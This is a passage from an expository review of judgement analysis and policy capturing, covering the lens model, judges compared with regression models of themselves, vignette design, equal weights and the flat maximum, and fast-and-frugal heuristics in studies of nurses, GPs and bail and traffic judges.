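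The psychology experts' achievement was very low, but their average G of 0.17 is weak evidence about why. Together with an average R_e of 0.80, it suggests that the records contained plenty of information and the experts misused it. But the study of inmates had 17 cues. If the regression included all of them, it would explain about 53% of the variance even in random outcomes, giving an R_e of about 0.73. A criterion model with such noisy weights would match anyone's policy poorly.

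Achievement can depend more on the task than on the judge. In a 1997 study by Stewart and two colleagues, two expert and two student weather forecasters had achievement of 0.96 for temperature but only 0.71 to 0.74 for rain or snow.

### Do experts weight cues better than novices?

In Karelaia and Hogarth's table, experts have a significantly lower G than novices. The two groups mostly did different tasks, so this may not mean that training makes people weight cues worse. Researchers tend to give students simple problems with a few cues and an outcome generated by a formula, and experts real problems. The experts' tasks were less predictable, and C was much higher in them.

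When Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for R_e and C, experts and novices no longer differed in G or in achievement. The experts were more consistent, but not enough to be noticeably more accurate. Kaufmann and colleagues, who selected studies more strictly, also found almost no difference in achievement, which was 0.37 for experts and 0.40 for students.

Controlling for C may be unfair to the experts. Karelaia and Hogarth treat C as a feature of the task, but it also rises when a judge notices something relevant that the researcher didn't record, and holding C constant removes the benefit of noticing it. The experts' average C of 0.17 could therefore partly reflect their expertise. Only studies that give experts and novices the same cases can settle this, and few exist.

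### Learning from outcomes and learning about the task

Experts might fail to improve because experience gives them the wrong kind of information. Researchers have compared three kinds of feedback. *Outcome feedback* is the true answer to each case, given after the judge's verdict. *Cognitive feedback* describes the judge's own policy, such as the captured weights. *Task information* describes how the cues relate to the criterion, for example that respiration rate predicts deterioration much better than temperature does.

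Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first and last blocks of trials in the learning studies. Over about 100 trials, achievement rose by an average of 0.18 from an initial 0.41. It rose by 0.29 with task information, 0.21 with cognitive feedback and 0.15 with outcome feedback, but it also rose by 0.26 in the ten tasks with no feedback. These raw figures are hard to compare because the groups started at different levels, and people who start low have more room to improve.

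After adjusting for the starting level and other features of the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information improved G·R_s, the part of achievement that depends on the judge's weights and consistency, by roughly an extra 0.1. They found no benefit from outcome or cognitive feedback. The evidence for task information is moderate, because its advantage wasn't reliable in achievement itself.

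Outcomes are hard to learn from because, at the average R_e of 0.79, the cues leave 38% of the variance in the criterion unexplained. Even a nurse with perfect weights would see some patients deteriorate after she had judged them safe, and she couldn't tell from one such patient whether her weights were wrong or the patient was unlucky. Doctors often don't learn the outcome at all. Kaufmann and colleagues mention patients who don't come back, patients who go to another doctor, and diagnoses that stay uncertain.

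### The judge against the model of the judge

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinicians with statistical formulas, and concluded that the formulas predicted better. Such formulas have an advantage because researchers fit them to known outcomes. For the 1970 paper "Man versus model of man", Lewis Goldberg instead took clinicians who had judged from a personality test whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, and fitted a regression to each clinician's judgements. Goldberg did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit these models, yet on average they were slightly more accurate than the clinicians.

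Others soon found the same thing. In a 1971 study, 98 psychology students predicted the first-year grades of graduate students from 110 profiles. The judges' achievement was 0.33, and by Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, models of the judges would have reached 0.50. A year later, Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that both models of outcomes and models of judges had outperformed human judges. This holds when every cue is first coded so that a higher value always points in the same direction.

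The lens model equation predicts this result whenever judges lose more accuracy through inconsistency than they gain from knowledge the regression missed. With the field averages in the table above, C would have to exceed about 0.25 for the judge to outperform the model, but it averages 0.09. With the averages for experts, the threshold is about 0.23 and C is 0.17, so experts should come close to matching their models, and they do. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate the model's advantage at 0.01 for experts and 0.11 for novices.

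Kaufmann and Wittmann got similar results from their 52 tasks. The models outperformed the judges by 0.07 on average, by 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the evidence doesn't establish that models of experts outperform the experts. They count 42 tasks in which the model did better, though in several the difference rounds to zero.

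They also report a much larger advantage, 0.23, after correcting for measurement error. That figure is the models' corrected accuracy of 0.62 minus the judges' uncorrected 0.39. Subtracting the judges' corrected 0.45 instead would give 0.17. Even 0.17 may be too high, since the correction assumes that the judges and the models have better measurements than anyone does. All of these estimates also come from the same cases used to derive the weights.

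The model can fail to beat the judge for several reasons. If the judge is already very consistent, the model has little to improve, which may be why the weather forecasters' models were exactly as accurate as the forecasters. If the judge's weights are useless, as with Einhorn's pathologists, applying them consistently doesn't help. And if the judge uses information that the regression leaves out, the model loses it. This might explain why insurance managers in a 1976 study, who predicted the success of salesmen from as many as 64 pieces of information, beat their models by 0.08, although their achievement was only 0.13.

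The results can also differ when the task looks the same. In Todd's study, which Hammond reanalysed in 1955, the models were 0.05 more accurate than the clinicians who estimated IQs from inkblot tests. The clinicians in Grebstein's 1963 study also estimated IQs from inkblot tests, but they were 0.14 to 0.17 more accurate than their models. Grebstein had only 30 patients, which is very few for estimating the weights of ten cues.

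In most practical uses, someone still has to supply the cue values. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the model's advantage was 0.10 when the researcher supplied them but only 0.05 when judges had to work them out themselves. Einhorn's pathologists would have been useful for coding the slides, even though their severity ratings were worthless.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A study of real cases needs outcomes, but the experts' own decisions often determine which outcomes exist. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. An insurance company has no sales record for someone it didn't hire, and a university has no grades for someone it turned away.

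The simplest effect is that the remaining cases are too alike. Suppose a test score correlates 0.50 with later grades among all applicants. If a university admits the top half by test score, the correlation among its students will be only about 0.33. Kaufmann and colleagues set out a formula that includes a correction for this, but they don't list it among the corrections they made.

The problem is worse when the selectors used information that isn't in the records. Suppose a committee gives equal weight to school grades and an interview, which is the best weighting because the two are uncorrelated and predict success equally well. It admits the top half of applicants, and nobody records the interview scores. An admitted student with poor grades must have interviewed well, so grades and interview scores correlate at about −0.47 among those admitted. Students with poor grades then do better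 than their grades suggest, and a regression of success on grades gives a weight only about half of what it would be among all applicants. A researcher who compared this weight with the committee's policy would wrongly conclude that the committee overrated grades.

Sometimes the criterion is itself a judgement. In one study that Kaufmann and colleagues include, 13 physicians rated the severity of heart failure, and the criterion was one other physician's opinion. In another, general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and the criterion came from an expert on the guidelines. The achievements of 0.62 and 0.53 measure agreement with a colleague, who may rely on the same mistaken cues. The nurses' study has a milder version of the problem. Patients counted as "at risk" if doctors later moved them to intensive care, and those doctors presumably looked at respiration rate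 and consciousness too. Some of the apparent validity of those cues may just reflect how doctors make that decision.

Real cases also have correlated cues, which make regression weights imprecise. Among the 20 patients in the study by Yang and colleagues, the other four vital signs accounted for 82% of the variation in consciousness level. That overlap alone is enough to more than double the standard error of the weight for consciousness level. A regression can still predict well when cues are correlated, so achievement and the accuracy of the model of the judge are more trustworthy than any statement about which cue a judge overuses.

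Finally, nearly all the figures in both meta-analyses are averages over the judges in a study, because few papers report results for individual judges. A group's average policy can be sensible even if many of its members' policies aren't. Yang and colleagues fitted regressions to participants' verdicts on written cases. Respiration rate had the largest average weight and was also the best predictor of the outcome, but only 62 of the 97 participants gave it the most weight.

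## What constructed cases add: policy capturing with vignettes

Real cases have correlated cues and missing combinations of cue values, and often lack known outcomes. A researcher can avoid the first two problems by inventing cases, usually as short descriptions called *vignettes*, and choosing how far each cue varies and which values occur together. But invented cases have no actual outcomes, so most vignette studies have no criterion.

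### Building the cases

In 1987 Sherer, Schwab and Heneman published a study of how supervisors at a private hospital decide on pay rises. The supervisors read about employees who differed in five respects and recommended a rise for each. These differences included whether the employee's performance was average or superior, whether it was consistent, whether their current salary was low, medium or high, and whether they had a job offer from another organisation.

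Researchers usually choose the cues by interviewing people who do the job or by reading the literature. Including cues that ought not to matter can be useful. Brehaut, Poses and colleagues (2007), in *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, planned a survey about prescribing antibiotics for sore throats. Its possible cues included fever and cough, which help predict a bacterial infection, and the patient's occupation, which doesn't.

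The researcher then chooses the values that each cue can take, called its *levels*, and combines them. A *full factorial* design uses every combination once. The four pay-rise factors described above give 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 employees, and a fifth factor with two levels would double that to 48. Crossing the levels leaves the cues uncorrelated, as in the experiments that Brunswik criticised.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as cues are added. Brehaut and colleagues wanted to vary eight cues, which at two levels each would give 256 patients. They planned to use only 16, in a *fractional factorial* design, which uses a subset of the combinations chosen to keep the cues uncorrelated.

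Suppose the cues are fever, cough and swollen lymph nodes, each present or absent. A researcher could use four of the eight possible combinations: fever alone, cough alone, swollen nodes alone, and all three together. Each sign is then present in half of the cases, and no two signs are correlated. Now suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics only for a fever without a cough and ignores lymph nodes. The doctor would prescribe only in the case with fever alone. A regression would still give swollen nodes a negative weight as large as the one for cough, because the researcher can't use these four cases to separate the effect of nodes from the joint effect of fever and cough.

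With eight cues, a well-chosen set of 16 cases separates the effect of each cue from the joint effects of pairs, but it can't separate the joint effects of different pairs from each other. This is a serious drawback if judges use cues in combination. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks described by 11 factors, and found that for both, the effect of one factor often depended on another.

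### How many cases, and why repeat some?

The researcher shuffles the cases, includes some duplicates, collects the verdicts and fits a separate regression for each judge. The researcher should leave some cases out of the regression to check whether the fitted model predicts the judge's verdicts on them. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, report that textbooks often recommend testing a captured policy on real cases, but that researchers rarely run this test.

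The usual rule of thumb, from Ray Cooksey's textbook, is five to ten cases per cue, with no more than 60 cases and six cues in one study to limit judges' fatigue.

Five cases per cue are enough to identify a cue that dominates a judge's verdicts, but not to rank the cues. Suppose a judge gives equal weight to five uncorrelated cues, which together explain 75% of the variance in the verdicts. Each standardised weight is then about 0.39. With 25 cases, or five per cue, the 95% confidence interval for each weight runs from about 0.15 to 0.63, and two weights must differ by about 0.34 for the difference to be statistically significant. With 50 cases the interval narrows to between 0.24 and 0.54, and with 100 to between 0.29 and 0.49.

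Duplicates measure *test-retest reliability*, the correlation between a judge's two verdicts on the same cases. If the reliability is 0.78, random variation makes up 22% of the variance in the verdicts, so no model could explain more than 78% of the variance in new verdicts. If a regression explains only 60%, the judge must be doing something systematic that the regression misses. With real cases this could be an unrecorded cue, but the researcher wrote everything the judge saw in a vignette, so a nonlinear rule or a combination of cues is more likely.

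The 0.78 figure is the average reliability that Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues (2021) found in *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique*. Only 164 of the 955 policy-capturing studies they examined reported test-retest reliability. The average may be somewhat too high, since judges who recognise a duplicate case can repeat their earlier answer, and researchers who measure reliability may be more careful in other ways. Reliability was higher on paper than online.

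### Pay rises and back pain

Sherer, Schwab and Heneman found that the factors behind a pay rise varied appreciably between supervisors. Deshpande and Schoderbek (1993), in *Pay-Allocations by Managers*, later used a similar method on a larger scale, collecting 48 decisions from each of 65 managers, 3,120 in all. The five factors were the subordinate's performance, special skills, current salary, likelihood of leaving and difficulty of replacement. All five had statistically significant effects in the expected direction. With that many decisions even a tiny effect can be significant, so this is weak evidence that all five mattered much, and it doesn't show that any one manager used them all.

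*Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* (Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues, 2018) reports the weights for each judge in a study of Irish general practitioners (GPs). Twenty-eight GPs were posted a booklet of 34 cases, all about the same fictional patient, James, a 45-year-old factory worker with five years of back pain and no clear cause. The cases differed only in five bars on a chart, which showed James's current pain and his problems with mobility, self-esteem, sleep and motivation, each on a scale from 1 to 100. The GPs rated the severity of each case and the risk of future disability, both from 1 to 6.

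The next table lists the percentage of GPs who gave each cue the largest weight.

| Cue | Current severity | Future disability |
|---|---|---|
| Pain right now | 50% | 14% |
| Mobility | 36% | 14% |
| Self-esteem | 7% | 18% |
| Sleep | 7% | 14% |
| Motivation | 0% | 39% |

The same GPs used the cues in the same charts differently for the two questions. This is good evidence that a captured policy depends on the question as well as the judge. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because both questions appeared on every page and the GPs may have felt they ought to answer them differently.

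The regressions explained an average of 78% of the variance in the severity ratings and 71% in the disability ratings. Five cues would explain about 15% of the variance in random ratings of 34 cases, and adjusting for this lowers the averages to about 74% and 66%. Dwyer and colleagues interpret the lower figure for disability as a sign that GPs rated it less consistently, and conclude that GPs need more support in judging future disability. But all 34 cases were different, so the study can't show whether the GPs rated disability erratically or followed a more complicated rule. Dwyer and colleagues mention that GPs may have their own theories of how disability develops.

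They also used cluster analysis, which groups judges with similar weights. For disability they found two groups. Nine GPs relied mainly on mobility and pain, and 19 on motivation, self-esteem and, to a lesser extent, sleep. James is an invented patient, so there is no real outcome to show which group was right. For severity they found only one group, but the GPs still disagreed. One put 98% of the total weight on pain and another put 90% on mobility.

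### Which cue matters most?

Crossing the cues makes their weights easy to separate. McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, explains this with university applicants judged on test scores and grade averages. If every applicant is good on both or bad on both, a committee that cares mostly about test scores will rank them in the same order as one that cares mostly about grades. The two committees' rankings differ only when some applicants are good on one and bad on the other. If the two cues correlate at 0.8, a researcher needs five times as many cases to measure the difference between their weights as precisely as with uncorrelated cues.

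Importance is also simpler to define when cues are uncorrelated. Each cue's standardised weight then equals its correlation with the verdicts, and the squared weights add up to R², the share of variance that the regression explains. When cues are correlated, the weights usually differ from the correlations and their squares usually don't add up to R². Statisticians have proposed several ways of dividing R² among correlated cues.

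*Dominance analysis*, as *Comparing Predictors in Multivariate Regression Models* describes it, fits a regression to every possible subset of the cues and compares how much R² rises when each cue joins. A cue's average contribution across these regressions is its general dominance weight. *Relative weights analysis* is a quicker method with a similar aim. According to *Evaluating the Tonidandel & LeBreton Relative Weights Analysis Method*, it converts the cues into a set of uncorrelated variables, divides R² among those, and then assigns the shares back to the original cues. (Dwyer and colleagues also report "relative weights", but theirs are standardised regression weights divided by their total.)

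The two invented AI judges from the lens model calculations show how the measures differ. Length and correctness correlate at 0.4. One judge gives length positive weight, and the other gives it none.

| Measure | Likes length: correctness | Likes length: length | Ignores length: correctness | Ignores length: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised weight | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Squared correlation with verdicts | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
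| R² added when the cue joins last | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0 |
| General dominance or relative weight | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

With two cues, dominance analysis and relative weights give identical answers. Both assign length 8% of the explained variance in the verdicts of a judge who ignores it. If the cues correlated 0.8, that share would rise to 32%. These methods measure how much of the variation in verdicts is associated with each cue in a particular set of cases, which is useful for summarising predictions. Regression weights are better evidence that a judge uses a cue than either these measures or simple correlations.

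Standardised weights depend on how much each cue varies, which the researcher chooses in a vignette study. If the pay-rise study had compared superior employees with terrible ones instead of average ones, performance would probably have seemed more important, even if the supervisors' policies were the same. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* therefore recommends weights in each cue's original units, such as the extra percentage rise per thousand dollars of salary. If a judge's rule is a weighted sum, these weights don't depend on the cues' ranges or the correlations between them. But they don't show whether salary matters more than a job offer unless someone decides how many dollars to compare with one offer.

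### Cases that never occur

Brunswik's objection to removing natural correlations also applies to crossed vignettes. Crossing produces cases that are rare or impossible, which he compared to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". A nurse who sees a patient breathing very fast may expect other signs of deterioration. In a fully crossed design those signs are missing as often as they are present, and the nurse might work through the cues one by one instead of forming a quick impression. The study would then capture a policy that the nurse doesn't use on a ward.

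Even Brunswik's followers mostly ignored the objection. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 74 policy-capturing studies in Brunswik's tradition, 42 of which used invented cases. Of those 42, 33 crossed the cues in a factorial design, and none of the 33 removed unrealistic cases afterwards. Only three of the 42 were designed to preserve the properties of the real environment.

Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared policies captured from representative and unrepresentative cases. Six of them reported differences. The most striking difference was in a study where seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. Each expert appeared to use between nine and eleven cues when rating 64 invented pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when rating real pigs from photographs.

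This doesn't show that the experts changed their policy, because a regression on only eight photographs has little chance of finding more than two or three significant cues, whatever policy the expert uses. A study of shopping centres found the opposite, with four significant cues for invented centres and ten for real ones. Counting significant cues is a bad way to compare designs that differ in the number of cases and in how strongly the cues correlate with each other.

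In a better comparison, the same students rated how likely they were to buy the cars in a crossed set and in a set with more plausible correlations between the features. The weights on two of the five cues differed significantly between the sets, but the two captured policies predicted the students' ratings of further cars equally well. That is a fairly small effect, though the second set's correlations were still weaker than those among real cars.

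Dhami and colleagues find stronger evidence in research on overconfidence. People answering questions about randomly chosen German cities were right 72% of the time and 71% confident on average. With questions the researchers selected, they were right 53% of the time and 67% confident. The choice of cases can therefore change conclusions about how well people judge, but this experiment didn't measure cue weights.

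### Written patients and simulated patients

Another worry about vignettes is that reading about a patient differs from seeing one. Yang and colleagues tested this directly by having nurses judge the same 25 cases, with the same vital signs, first on paper and then on a computerised mannequin. Where a written case said that the patient was "reacting to pain", for example, the nurses in the simulation heard the mannequin moan. They read most of the other signs from a bedside monitor.

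| | Written cases | Mannequin |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Agreement on repeated cases | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Nurses who gave respiration rate the most weight | 62 of 97 | 60 of 97 |

Only the fall in achievement was clearly significant, while the fall in G was borderline (p = 0.051). All the nurses judged the written cases first, so practice should have helped them with the mannequin, but they still did slightly worse. The written cases therefore seem to have slightly overstated the nurses' accuracy while giving a similar picture of their policies.

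Both versions used real patients' vital signs, with their natural correlations, so the study tested the effect of how a case is presented. It did not test Brunswik's objection to artificial combinations of cues, so the result does not support crossed designs. Even the mannequin lacked much of what a nurse on a ward would notice, such as the patient's pallor.

Presentation seems to matter more when the summary is much tidier than the original. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002), 40 recruiters judged either 60 résumés or short profiles of the same applicants. With profiles, the recruiters agreed more with one another and used the cues differently, and the regression explained their judgments better. The high R² values for the Irish GPs may therefore be partly due to the bar charts, because doctors in a consulting room have to work out how motivated a patient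 is and may reach different conclusions.

Responses to vignettes can also fail to predict what people do at work. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found no significant correlation between GPs' responses to written cases and their actual referral rates, and another in which physicians ordered fewer tests in practice than for hypothetical patients.

### The case for unusual cases

McClelland accepts that representative cases have advantages, but argues that busy professionals won't judge enough of them. Most cases drawn at random are near the average on every cue, so they contain little information about the weights. If a researcher uses only values two standard deviations above and below the mean, the cue has four times the variance it would have in a random sample, and a quarter as many cases will estimate its weight equally well. But two extreme values can't reveal a curve, such as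 a preference for medium-length answers, so the researcher would also need some cases in the middle.

McClelland also thinks unusual cases are important in themselves. An admissions committee will easily agree about an applicant with high test scores and high grades, but its members are likely to disagree about one with a test score of 1450 out of 1600 and a mediocre grade average of 2.85 out of 4. A random sample might contain so few such applicants that the committee would seem more united than it is.

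But the most efficient design would include an applicant with a perfect test score and a grade average of zero. McClelland concedes that such cases produce arbitrary judgments and lead experts to dismiss the exercise. He suggests either limiting a crossed design to plausible combinations or starting with a small representative sample and adding a few extreme but believable cases. The researcher can then apply the captured weights to a representative set of cases to estimate R² and the other lens model quantities for the judge's ordinary work.

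This last step assumes that judges weight the cues the same way in ordinary cases as in unusual ones, which Brunswik doubted. A researcher can test the assumption by using the captured policy to predict the same judge's verdicts on real cases. The test should include cases with conflicting cues, because when the cues all point the same way, even a policy with the wrong weights will predict well.

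## Different models that fit the same judgements

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, called a regression fitted to a judge's verdicts a *paramorphic representation* because it may reproduce the verdicts without describing how the judge reached them. He borrowed the term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are forms of calcium carbonate with the same chemical formula but different crystal structures. Aragonite can turn into calcite over time, and mineralogists call the result a *paramorph*. Hoffman compared the regression to the chemical formula, which can be correct without describing the crystal's structure.

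In Hoffman's example, one judge might add two cues, X + Y, while another might calculate √(X² + Y² + 2XY), which always gives the same answer if the cues are positive. No number of judgements could show which calculation a judge performs. This didn't trouble Hoffman, who thought that a model of judgement only has to predict the judgements and need not resemble what happens in the judge's mind.

More often, two rules give different answers on some cases, but the study includes few such cases. A researcher can then tell the rules apart by including more of them.

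### Why weighted sums fit so many judges

During the 1960s researchers tried to improve on the weighted sum of cues with logarithms, products of cues and branching rules. Rorer reports in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures* that after ten years of these attempts, the weighted sum still predicted judges' decisions about as well as any alternative. Either people do add up cues, or the methods couldn't detect when they did something else.

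Rorer and his colleagues at the Oregon Research Institute programmed a computer with 11 known decision rules. Each rule rated 64 imaginary applicants to medical school, who covered every combination of three cues (a test score, college grades and an interview rating) at four levels from 0 to 3. The researchers then analysed the ratings as if they had come from a person. One rule multiplied the test score by the grades, so an applicant with a top score and grades of 0 got a rating of 0. A weighted sum of the cues still correlated 0.88 with that rule's ratings. Realistic amounts of random error would have made most signs of the more complicated rules statistically non-significant.

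Dawes gave three reasons for such results in 1972. First, in most tasks researchers had studied, a cue points in the same direction whatever the other cues are. For example, a higher test score is never a bad sign. A weighted sum approximates any such rule fairly well. Second, random error in the verdicts shrinks all the standardised weights by the same factor, on average, so it doesn't hide their relative sizes. Third, error in the cues brings the best rule closer to a weighted sum. Suppose students succeed only if their ability and motivation both exceed some threshold. If tests measure the two imperfectly, a student just below a threshold on one test may really be above it. The best boundary between likely successes and likely failures then becomes a smooth curve, which approaches a straight line as the error grows.

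Dawes concluded that weighted sums are very useful for making decisions but are "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit too easily.

Linear models fail badly when one cue reverses the meaning of another. Rorer's group had looked for real examples for more than ten years and found good ones only in the stock market. Heavy trading is supposed to be a good sign when prices are rising and a bad sign when they are falling. If a study contained equal numbers of rising and falling markets, a regression could give trading volume a weight of zero for a broker who relied on it every time.

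### Equal weights and the flat maximum

Even if a judge uses a weighted sum, quite different weights can produce nearly the same judgements. Suppose three standardised cues all correlate 0.5 with one another. A sum with weights of 3, 2 and 1 has a variance of 25, a sum with equal weights of 1 has a variance of 6, and their covariance is 12. The two sums therefore correlate 12/√(25 × 6), or 0.98. With uncorrelated cues, they correlate 6/√(14 × 3), or 0.93. If the 3:2:1 weights were the best possible and their sum correlated 0.60 with the criterion, the equally weighted sum would correlate 0.59 with it for the correlated cues and 0.56 for the uncorrelated ones.

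Even reversing the cues' order of importance leaves the weighted sums strongly correlated. Weights of 3:2:1 and 1:2:3 give sums that correlate 0.92 when the cues correlate 0.5 with each other, and 0.71 when the cues are uncorrelated.

The explanation is geometric. For uncorrelated cues, the correlation between two weighted sums is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, drawn as arrows. The cosine falls slowly as the angle grows from zero, and the weights 3:2:1 and 1:1:1 are only 22 degrees apart. A plot of accuracy against the weights would therefore be nearly level near its peak. Dawes calls this a *flat maximum*, a term he takes from von Winterfeldt and Edwards.

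Positive correlations between the cues make the top flatter, and negative ones make it steeper. Suppose one AI judge gives correctness twice the weight of length, and another does the reverse. Ignoring noise, their scores will correlate 0.93 if correctness and length correlate 0.5, but only 0.50 if correctness and length correlate −0.5. As with McClelland's admissions committees, the difference in weights matters most when the cues conflict.

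Dawes calls a linear model *improper* if its weights are not fitted to the criterion. He and Bernard Corrigan tested an extreme kind, giving each cue the right sign but a weight of random size. They built 10,000 such models for each of five tasks. The table shows how well models with different weights predicted the criterion, with the best possible weights in the last column.

| Task | Weights from judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Best weights |
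|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Assigned value of ellipses | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Dawes had argued that models of judges outperform the judges because they extract the judges' valid principles and remove the noise. After seeing these results, he wrote, "I was wrong." Weights from judges were no better overall than random ones, and equal weights beat both in every task. An accurate model of a judge therefore shows that the judge knows whether each cue predicts a higher or lower outcome, but it is poor evidence that the judge knows how much each cue matters.

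The same applies to G, the match between the criterion model and the judge model. Dividing each figure in the table by the one in the last column gives G. Random weights give an average G between 0.65 and 0.74 in the four tasks about people, and 0.87 for the ellipses. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages for experts and for field studies also fall between 0.65 and 0.74. The comparison is rough because their averages come from other tasks, but a G of about 0.7 doesn't show that a judge has learned the right weights. Even a G of 0.98 doesn't prove it, as the three-cue example shows.

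The maximum isn't always so flat. In the neurosis task, which had 861 patients, weights estimated from one group of patients reached 0.46 on others, well above the 0.34 for equal weights. The two grade tasks had only 90 students for ten cues, and the estimated weights did slightly worse than equal ones on new cases.

### Rules that stop at the first decisive cue

Some psychologists doubt that people combine cues by weighting them. Gerd Gigerenzer and others have proposed *fast-and-frugal heuristics*, simple rules that ignore most of the available information. The best known is *take-the-best*, a rule for choosing between two options. The judge considers the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and picks the option it favours. Later cues can't outweigh that one, however many of them favour the other option.

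One of Rorer's 11 rules works similarly. It admits any applicant with a test score of 3 and rejects any with a score of 0. If the score is 1 or 2, it applies the same test to the grades, and if they are also 1 or 2, to the interview. Applicants with a 1 or 2 on all three go on a waiting list. If we code rejection as 0, the waiting list as 1 and admission as 2, a regression on the 64 applicants gives the test score, grades and interview weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15. The weighted sum correlates 0.82 with the decisions. A researcher might well report that the committee considers all three cues and weights them 4:2:1, although it decides on half the applicants using the test score alone.

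The weights would also change with a different pool of applicants. If every applicant had a test score of 1 or 2, the same rule would give the test score a weight of zero, and grades would appear to matter most.

The best-known field evidence for such heuristics comes from bail hearings. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, compared two models of bail decisions in two courts. One was a weighted sum of all the relevant information, as due process would require. The other was the *matching heuristic*, which checks a few cues for a reason to be strict, such as a request from the prosecution. It predicts a strict decision if it finds one and a lenient decision otherwise. The heuristic predicted decisions better in both courts. It relied on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, and Dhami concluded that the judges were "passing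 the buck".

In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) ran a similar comparison on 639 cases from two Israeli traffic judges and did not reproduce the result. They fitted each model to a random half of the cases, predicted whether the sentences in the other half were harsh or lenient, and repeated this 50 times. They also addressed an objection from the psychologist Arndt Bröder, that Dhami had chosen the best number of cues for the heuristic but had included all of them in the weighted sum.

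The weights needed attention too. In Dhami's method, a cue's weight was the share of cases with that cue that ended in a strict decision. If half of all decisions are strict, a cue that makes no difference gets a weight of 0.5, when it ought to get zero. Leiser and Schatzberg also tried the difference in that share between cases with and without the cue. With these weights, the weighted sum did significantly better than Dhami's version of the heuristic. When they improved the heuristic as well, the two models came out about equal. (The 50 splits reuse the same cases, so the significance tests make the results look more certain than they are.)

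The improved heuristic used fewer than two cues on average, while the weighted sum used between six and nine. Both models were right only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Leiser and Schatzberg find it remarkable that so few cues did nearly as well, but if nine cues barely predict the sentences, leaving out seven of them can't reduce accuracy much. The heuristic's accuracy is therefore hardly evidence that the judges ignored the other cues.

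A deeper problem with these contests is that different models can predict the same decisions. The matching heuristic predicts a strict decision if at least one cue on its list is present. A judge who read the whole file and was strict if it contained any of those cues would make exactly the same decisions, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether the judge stopped early or in what order the judge looked at the cues. A weighted sum can also reproduce the heuristic by giving each listed cue a weight of 1, ignoring the rest, and setting the threshold for a strict decision at 1. Similarly, a weighted sum can reproduce take-the-best when all the cues are yes-or-no. With three cues, for example, weights of 4, 2 and 1 always lead to the same choice, because each weight is larger than the sum of those after it. Both studies therefore compared the heuristic only with particular ways of setting the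 weights and threshold, and its better performance in Dhami's study doesn't rule out weighted sums in general.

### Cues whose effect depends on other cues

Clinicians have often said that they look at the pattern of a patient's scores and don't just add them up. Psychologists call this *configural* judgement. Hoffman tested it on a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and gave a detailed account of how he combined them. He said that some scores mattered only in pairs and that extreme scores mattered much more than middling ones. Hoffman built a model to match this account. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum.

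This counts against that particular model, but a researcher who guesses the wrong pattern will miss a real one. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment: Meehl's data revisited* reanalysed a set of clinicians' judgements that earlier researchers had searched for such patterns without success. Its model added a measure of *scatter*, how far a patient's scores differ from one another, and fitted the judgements better than the weighted sum did. Scatter would matter if, for example, a clinician paid most attention to a patient's worst score. Two patients with the same average would then get different verdicts if only one had an alarming score.

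Leiser and Schatzberg found an interaction with more serious consequences. One of their judges gave harsh sentences to 45% of Jewish defendants who came to court and 49% of those who didn't. For Arab defendants the figures were 46% and 89%. A weighted sum can represent this only as one penalty for being Arab and another for being absent, which would wrongly imply that the judge also sentenced Arab defendants who came to court more harshly. Only about 28 defendants were both Arab and absent, and the researchers had tried several sets of cues before choosing this one, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Adding such combinations to the matching heuristic raised its accuracy across both judges' cases only from 59% to 60%, so a model's overall fit is a poor guide to whether it has missed a rule that severely affects a few people.

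The clearest evidence against fixed weights comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Intuitive Numerical Prediction*, Birnbaum (1976) trained 53 students to predict a number from one cue at a time. A weak cue correlated 0.45 with the number and a strong cue 0.89. The students then made predictions from two cues that they knew were unrelated to each other. The best weight for the weak cue is 0.067 whatever the other cue is. The students gave it 0.064 when the other cue was also weak, but only 0.035 when the other cue was strong. Of the 53 students, 47 showed this pattern.

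A regression fitted to either set of pairs correlated 0.98 with the students' average predictions. A researcher who used only the weak pairs would have concluded that the students weight cues almost perfectly, and one who used only the mixed pairs would have concluded that they underweight both cues.

Birnbaum explains the results by averaging. Each cue suggests a value s, the judge starts from an initial guess s₀, and the prediction is

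(w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

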